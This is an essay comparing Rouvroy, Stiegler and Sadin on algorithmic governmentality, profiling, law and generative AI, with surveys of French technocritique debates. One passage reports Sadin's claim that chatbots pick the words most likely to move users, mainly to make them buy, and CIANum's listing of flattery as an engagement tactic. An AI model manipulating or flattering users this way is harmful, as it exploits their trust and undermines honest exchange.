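In her lecture on 7 October 2014 in Stiegler's seminar at the Centre Pompidou, Rouvroy argued that enthusiasts for big data forget what is not recorded. Databases contain what happened, so they cannot contain the future or the projects and utopias that people never carried out. She also thought that misery and pity were hard to digitise, and gave the example of software that estimates whether a prisoner will reoffend. A judge who releases someone against the software's recommendation takes personal responsibility for any new crime, which makes even a recommendation hard to ignore.

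Stiegler praised her analysis but disagreed about what escapes. He thought that everything could be digitised and that the question was whether it could be reduced to calculation. A court can record and transcribe a prisoner's plea for mercy, but someone still has to decide what to do about it. He also insisted that fact is not law. The world is unjust and always will be, he said, and law is a promise people make to each other about what they want it to be. Anyone who thinks that correlations make theory unnecessary has lost this distinction. He repeated his view that the system must destroy itself.

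Rouvroy partly conceded the point about digitisation, but replied that even if everything can be digitised, illness, pain and death still happen to bodies, and people could not live together without being affected by one another's suffering. She also wanted ways to preserve mistakes. A designer friend had told her that a wrong line on paper used to leave a mark, which sometimes suggested something better, but the undo command now erases the line completely.

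Rouvroy agreed entirely that law cannot be reduced to fact, but warned that lawyers increasingly defer to facts supplied by economists and others in order to seem effective and legitimate. Law has its own way of establishing truth. A confession, for example, counts as true in court because the law gives it that value, whatever actually happened. Rouvroy welcomed having several ways of establishing truth and did not want people to settle on one before they talk. She said that unforeseen disagreement makes public deliberation necessary.

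In *La vie n'est pas donnée* (2017), Rouvroy applies this idea to Emmanuel Macron's first presidential campaign, which used algorithms to process 25,000 answers to a door-to-door questionnaire. She objects that the campaign treated a political programme as something to deduce from opinions people had given separately and never debated. Even if Macron's team had summarised every answer correctly, nobody would have had to persuade a neighbour or change their mind.

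Rouvroy accepted Stiegler's description of the system as irrational but did not take up his prediction that it would fail. Her own work gives reasons to doubt that it would. She and Berns argue that when the system predicts wrongly, the error becomes new data that improves the model, so failures that might have caused a crisis make the system stronger. More than a decade later, companies still use profiles to sell advertising and credit, which fits her account better than his.

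### Truth, autonomy and the neighbour's data

Sadin believes that a new regime of truth is taking over, but Rouvroy told the seminar that she saw such regimes in crisis. In Foucault's sense, a regime of truth requires people to do something to establish the truth, such as confess, testify or examine evidence. Profiling lets institutions skip these steps. In *Des machines et des hommes* (2021), a debate with the sociologist Alain Ehrenberg, Rouvroy says that algorithmic models are neither true nor false, only reliable enough to justify acting on them.

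This dispute is partly about words. In 2013 Rouvroy and Berns wrote of a "new digital regime of truth", and in the lecture she still accepted the term in a broad sense. But the difference matters in practice. If Sadin is right, teaching people to doubt the results should weaken the system's authority, and this may well work on drivers who trust Waze. But doubt doesn't help the woman without life insurance, who may know that her profile is nonsense and still have no cover, so Rouvroy explains her situation better.

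Rouvroy is less convincing when she says that models are neither true nor false. A lender's model that gives a group of borrowers a 20 per cent chance of default is wrong if only 2 per cent of them default. The borrowers need to be able to say so, and they lose that argument if profiles cannot be true or false.

Sadin and Rouvroy are further apart on autonomy. Sadin defends a human being who judges and chooses independently. Rouvroy said in 2014, "Nous n'avons jamais été autonomes" ("We have never been autonomous"), and called the autonomous, rational subject a fiction that is useful to law. She defends a more modest claim, that people do not always do everything they are capable of and can explain themselves afterwards. A prisoner whose profile matches that of typical reoffenders may still not reoffend, even if he is not free of every influence. Sutherland's objection that nobody ever had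 the autonomy Sadin defends therefore does not apply to Rouvroy's position.

She and Berns are also calmer than Sadin about what is happening to the individual. They reject the idea that technology is simply dissolving people's sense of self, since many users of social networks work on theirs obsessively. They allow that automating trivial choices could free people for more interesting or generous things. They worry that people get fewer occasions to account for themselves and so to become subjects.

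Yet Rouvroy ended her reply to Stiegler with an explanation that Sadin could have written. She said big data was only a symptom of a certain laziness, which leads people to let algorithms decide for them. This may be true of an official who signs whatever the software recommends, but it is a poor explanation of what happens to the people he decides about, who may have had no say.

The disagreement about remedies follows from how profiles work. Rouvroy pointed out that even someone who disconnects completely remains exposed, because others can infer a good deal about them from a neighbour's data. This is a serious problem for refusal as a personal decision, but less so for the collective refusal that Sadin also wants, since an insurer that uses no profiles does not use the neighbour's data either.

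Rouvroy looks to law and public deliberation, and she has advised on policy. The University of Namur lists her 2016 appointment to a six-member ethics advisory group of the European Union. She considers rights over personal data necessary but insufficient, because profiling can work with anonymous data about other people. She proposes a more demanding standard, under which a decision is just when the person who makes it can give reasons for it and stand by them in the particular case, not merely when it matches the result of a calculation.

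This is easier to apply than Sadin's list of values, because a rejected applicant can ask who decided and why. It also shows how law could help even though pre-emption avoids the courts. Legislators can require institutions to tell people that a profile affected them, give reasons and hear their objections. The EU's Court of Justice moved in this direction in December 2023, when it ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if lenders draw heavily on it. But Rouvroy does not specify which correlations legislators should ban, and a bank can give clear reasons for an unfair policy.

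### Systems that talk

Rouvroy told the seminar in 2014 that the market value of language had collapsed. She meant that government by profiles did not need testimony, confession or anything else people put into words. Companies now compete to sell machines that converse. *Dans le capitalisme des mots* (Guillaud, 2026) reviews a book by Frédéric Kaplan, whose work on Google Stiegler cited in the debate. Google made its fortune by auctioning words to advertisers. In this account, AI companies have taken possession of people's language and now sell it back to them.

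Sadin has taken up the same theme, telling Libération that chatbots interpret how users express themselves in order to choose the words most likely to move them, mainly to make them buy things. CIANum, a French advisory body on AI and digital technology, lists flattery and human-like design among the powerful ways to keep users engaged. Rouvroy's 2014 account does not cover this government through language.

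Conversations with chatbots also cast doubt on Rouvroy and Berns's claim that algorithmic governmentality produces no subjects. Lagdameo (2025), in *Digital Governmentality*, argues that systems such as ChatGPT create new ways of becoming a subject. The argument is plausible, since a woman who asks a chatbot whether to leave her husband has to put her fears and motives into words, which Rouvroy thought algorithmic governmentality made unnecessary.

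Rouvroy does not seem to have published a statement on generative AI in 2025 or 2026, so any answer on her behalf has to come from her earlier work. She could say that a company can still break the conversation into data and build a profile from it, and that the woman has told it far more than she would have told a forum. She could also repeat a remark from the lecture, that the machine answers for you, which is now literally the case when someone has a chatbot write their letter of complaint.

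Rouvroy's standard for a just decision is still the most useful part of her work here. A bank's chatbot might ask a customer why she missed two payments, respond sympathetically and explain in excellent prose why she cannot have a loan. If her score had settled the matter before she typed anything, the bank has bypassed her as completely as if it had used her profile without talking to her. She has had a hearing if an employee reads what she wrote and has the authority to change the decision.

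## How French debate sets the three side by side

The October 2014 debate between Rouvroy and Stiegler seems to be the only published discussion between any two of the three, so anyone comparing Sadin with the others has to work from their books. Few writers have made this comparison at length, and several of them work outside France.

### One meeting and several groupings

Aymard De Becker's master's thesis at UCLouvain in Belgium, *Défaire l'évidence de la gouvernementalité algorithmique* (2017), takes its subtitle, "L'excès du possible sur le probable" (the excess of the possible over the probable), from the published text of the 2014 debate. De Becker builds the central part on Rouvroy and Berns, whose articles he calls pioneering. A later chapter on automation sets Stiegler against the philosopher Luciana Parisi, who thinks that computation contains something no algorithm can compute.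 De Becker does not organise any chapter around Sadin, who had published at least five books on the subject by then.

In Quebec, Jonathan Folco and Jonathan Martineau's *Le Capital algorithmique* (2023) rejects Sadin and Stiegler, along with Ellul and the American historian Lewis Mumford, as technological determinists, people who think that technology follows its own course and shapes society. In *Misère de la théorie critique des algorithmes*, Maxime Ouellet (2024) objects that Folco and Martineau dismiss a whole tradition without discussing it. He finds the charge absurd in the case of Mumford, who argued that the pharaohs had organised people into a kind of machine, with very simple tools, long before the industrial age.

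The charge of determinism doesn't suit Sadin or Stiegler very well either, since refusing a technology and rebuilding it both assume that people can change its course. Stiegler comes closest to determinism when he predicts that the system must destroy itself. Ouellet had already taken Sadin as the starting point for an academic article, *Réflexion sur la subjectivité numérique à partir d'Éric Sadin* (2023).

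Benoît Labourdette names all three in his essay *Caring for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He borrows Stiegler's verb *panser*, to dress a wound, which sounds like *penser*, to think. He wants users and critics of AI to stop taking sides and look after their relations with each other and with the machines. Sadin is his main opponent. Labourdette thinks that AI's critics attack it from outside while depending on it, and he suspects that Sadin himself relies on digital navigation instead of road maps. He mentions Rouvroy in only one sentence, for her phrase "zone of recalcitrance", which he found in a book by the philosopher Frédéric Neyrat.

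The essay is a poor guide to the disagreement. Labourdette writes that a technology is good or bad depending on how people use and deploy it, a weaker claim than Alombert's view that the design matters too. His complaint about outsiders also overlooks the employees who described their own workplaces at Sadin's counter-summit. Although he says he doesn't agree with Sadin "at all", he likes some of the seven demands in *Le Désert de nous-mêmes*, including a right not to submit to pressure to adopt technology and a call for independent expertise.

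### The technocritique label

French commentators use the word "technocritique" for writers like Sadin. According to Sutherland, the engineer and philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy popularised it in 1975 as the name of a book series he edited for Seuil. The historian François Jarrige later applied it to a longer history in *Technocritiques* (2016), whose subtitle runs from the refusal of machines to protests against modern "technosciences". The label now covers people from the eighteenth century onwards who have little in common except doubts about technological progress. The French also apply it to American writers such as Shoshana Zuboff, who wrote *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*.

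Sadin fits the label easily, given his debt to Ellul, the writer most closely associated with it. IHU (2022) introduced him to Brazilian readers as Ellul's spiritual heir.

Stiegler fits the label only in part. He doubted that technology brings progress by itself, but he also founded an institute to develop better tools. The label can include that ambition. Jean-Marie Pottier (2024), in *A l'age de l'IA, faut-il briser nos machines ?*, an article for the magazine *Sciences humaines*, describes "neo-Luddites" who smash their smartphones with hammers, partly to ask what an emancipating technology would be. Stiegler asked the same question. Other technocritics reject it. In *À propos de l'IA*, the group Pièces et main d'œuvre mocks people who hope to redeem AI by calling it "green", "inclusive" or "ethical", and it would presumably object to Stiegler's term "contributory" for the same reason.

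Rouvroy fits least well because she objects to a way of governing, not to technological progress in general. De Becker places her work in a different tradition. He begins with the statistics that European states collected from the seventeenth century on, and with the censor, the official who counted citizens and oversaw their morals. In his account, data mining intensifies an old claim that numbers merely describe people, when they also set norms for their behaviour. Foucault is the main influence here, and the argument does not depend on Ellul.

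The sociologist Dominique Boullier offers a finer set of categories. Boullier, in *Critique du numérique, numérisation de la critique*, distinguishes four kinds of criticism:

- Denunciation applies a general theory, such as a critique of capitalism, to digital technology and often traces everything to one cause.
- A more reflective kind sets out the different choices that remain open.
- A third kind looks for a single principle that explains the digital age as such.
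- The last asks how digital data are changing the social sciences themselves.

Boullier then divides each kind by whether the critics only write or also build something. Sadin's books would mostly count as denunciation, which Boullier links to the radical essay, a genre he says the French particularly prize. Stiegler and Rouvroy both look for a principle that explains the digital age, but Stiegler also built things. Boullier warns against ranking the four kinds, but Sadin's critics have not followed this advice.

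### Three readerships

Sadin is the best known of the three as a critic of Silicon Valley. Sutherland cites a 2022 study by Henry Jones and Brian Sudlow, who call him Silicon Valley's "most outspoken and most frequently cited critic" in the French news media. They studied how journalists write about Silicon Valley, so their study does not show that Sadin was more famous than Stiegler in general. The coverage they studied also predates ChatGPT, which gave Sadin a much larger subject. Libération noted when it interviewed him in October 2025 that some people see him as a prophet of doom and others as an exceptionally clear-sighted whistle-blower.

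Sadin also has a large readership in Spanish. The Buenos Aires publisher Caja Negra brought out three of his books between 2017 and 2020, and Carmona (2020), who interviewed him for the Argentine newspaper *Clarín*, reported that critics and the public had received the first two enthusiastically. Scholars writing in Spanish cite him heavily, whereas Sutherland knew of only one substantial discussion in English before his own. Sadin has also written for the Latin American magazine *Nueva Sociedad*. One of his articles there approaches limits as an essayist would, in a way that readers without training in philosophy can follow. It opens with the Oulipo, the French writers who set themselves strict formal rules and believed that limits can free a writer's imagination.

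Sutherland finds Sadin and Stiegler similarly pessimistic about computing but says that Stiegler presumes much more knowledge of academic philosophy. Philosophers have taken up Stiegler's work, and Moore wrote his defence of it for a special journal issue called "The Truth of Stiegler". Stiegler's influence also continues through people who worked with him, such as Alombert. She helped to design the Plaine Commune programme between 2016 and 2020, according to Université Paris 8 (2024), and later sat on the National Digital Council, as Stiegler had. The university also lists her book *Penser avec Bernard Stiegler* (2025) and her seat on a committee of the CNIL, the French data-protection authority.

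Rouvroy's readers are mainly researchers. De Becker needed a concept precise enough to support a thesis, and Rouvroy's can be tested against a particular insurer or bank. She reaches other readers indirectly, as when Labourdette quotes Neyrat quoting her. But a small readership can be influential when it includes the people who draft rules, and she has advised the European Union on ethics.

### Is Sadin too loud?

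Academic critics tend to rank Sadin low because of how he argues. Thibault Le Texier, reviewing him in the journal *Quaderni* in 2014–2015, found him "more declamatory than argumentative" and compared his work to science fiction made from unscientific materials. Sadin often does declaim more than he argues, but the comparison to science fiction is much less convincing now. In 2018 he predicted that chatbots and virtual assistants would become almost the only interfaces between people and the world, which sounded far-fetched then but reasonably describes what AI companies are now trying to build. Academics have also questioned the rigour of Stiegler's later work.

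David Forest raised a political objection in a law journal in 2019, arguing that Sadin offers only the prospect of everyone concerned managing their own affairs, and so "unwittingly leads us back to the anti-political discourse of big tech". This is a shrewd criticism of the 2018 book, in which Sadin places his acts of refusal outside electoral politics. A technology investor who wants the state to leave people alone could agree with much of the book's advice. Sadin has since worked with unions and professional bodies, which answers part of the objection, but he still expects little from lawmakers. The objection applies less to Stiegler and Rouvroy, because their remedies depend on legislation.

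The artist Grégory Chatonsky and the literary scholar Yves Citton are impatient with this whole genre of criticism. In the journal *Multitudes* in 2024, they wrote that generative AI offers pleasures that "neither the technocritical pastors nor humanist priests will ever understand". Citton had written earlier about how digital systems deepen people's dependence, so he is not simply promoting the industry. But pleasure is a weak reply to Sadin, whose nightingales are delighted with their new device. To answer him, Chatonsky and Citton would have to show that people who play with these tools still learn to make things without them, or that they lose nothing important if they don't.

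Some of Sadin's friends also have doubts. In a warm review in A contretemps, Navarro forgives him for sometimes idealising the "humanist" past, but points out that the old chalk-and-blackboard schools also drilled children into accepting an unequal society. Some Third Republic teachers even had pupils carry rulers as rifles to teach them patriotism.

Sutherland gives the best defence of Sadin's tone. Despite his objections, he thinks people need blunt critics who refuse to treat the spread of AI as natural or inevitable. He also prefers Sadin's concrete refusals to the fleeting, symbolic "resistance" that media scholars used to celebrate. De Becker's thesis suggests another defence. He worries at the start that analysing digital technology requires a distance from it that nobody living with it has. An essayist can warn schools and unions without that distance, while they still have time to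 act. Sadin's counter-summit brought unions together, and a precise definition of algorithmic governmentality is unlikely to do that by itself.

Alarm can also direct attention to the wrong place. Sadin warns mainly that jobs will disappear. La Vie des idées (2025), reviewing a book on AI and work by the sociologist Juan Sebastián Carbonell, describes a different concern that Carbonell shares with his colleague Antonio Casilli. They argue that automation moves much of the work to badly paid people, usually in poorer countries, who label images and moderate content for the machines. Both can happen at once, but a union that prepared only for redundancies would overlook the people doing this work.

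### Welcoming the machines or refusing them

In June 2025 Franck Cochoy, a sociologist of markets at the University of Toulouse, published "Pour l'antiluddisme" in the online journal AOC. Nicolas Bonanni, a writer on the radical left, replied in September on the website lundi.am with *Les êtres humains sont-ils des machines comme les autres ?*. Bonanni (2025) is hostile to Cochoy's case but sets it out in some detail. According to Bonanni, Cochoy argues that people who deny AI an intelligence like their own are being anthropocentric, and he puts this "Luddism" on a level with racism, sexism and contempt for animals. Cochoy therefore proposes an open but prudent welcome for intelligent machines in democratic society, though Bonanni questions whether anyone has ever proposed an imprudent and undemocratic one.

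Bonanni's main argument is about the meaning of "intelligence". He accepts that machines have it in the sense of a stock of knowledge or success in reaching goals, but not in the sense of an ability to understand or a considerate way of living with one's surroundings. In his view, calling machines intelligent reduces human beings to calculators, as Hobbes did when he wrote that reason is only reckoning, and as economists did after him. He argues that women and colonised peoples have nothing to gain from that definition. He adds that, according to the International Labour Organization, AI threatens women's jobs three times as much as men's, and that mining for digital equipment fuels violence in Congo.

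Bonanni's claim that computers can answer "how" but never "why" is weak. Current models explain causes and prove theorems, and he himself expects them to take over more abilities that people now consider strictly human. His points about women's jobs and mining would hold even if machines understood everything. Cochoy's comparison with racism is weaker still, because racism is wrong in that it wrongs someone. He would have to show that a machine can be wronged, and its skill at imitating emotion doesn't establish that.

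Bonanni concludes that refusing AI is easy and fun. He recommends boycotting it daily, opposing new data centres and, on good days, throwing custard pies at AI's promoters. He calls AI a gadget, at least in the uses open to people without power, and says that anyone can do without it at work. That is hard to reconcile with his figures on threatened jobs, and an employee whose manager has installed the software may not find it easy or fun to refuse.

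None of the three took part in this exchange, but their positions suggest where they would stand. Sadin would be closest to Bonanni, since he too asks people to stop using chatbots and despises attempts to make AI acceptable. They would disagree about how much to refuse. Bonanni thinks a less destructive society would have to dismantle most of the industrial system, whereas Sadin accepts airlines using software to save fuel. Bonanni also denies that human intelligence is superior to that of other animals, which is harder to reconcile with Sadin's humanism.

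Stiegler would probably have agreed with Bonanni that calculation is only part of thinking, as his own distinction between understanding and reason implies, but refused to join the boycott. He would also have seen little value in Cochoy's welcoming the technology as a new member of society, since a pharmakon requires us to learn what it does and decide on the dose. Alombert's proposal to stop chatbots from saying "I" suggests a similar approach.

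Rouvroy shares Bonanni's suspicion of correlations that replace causes, but a personal boycott does little against profiling. She also would not need to settle what intelligence is, because her standard for a just decision applies however clever the software is.
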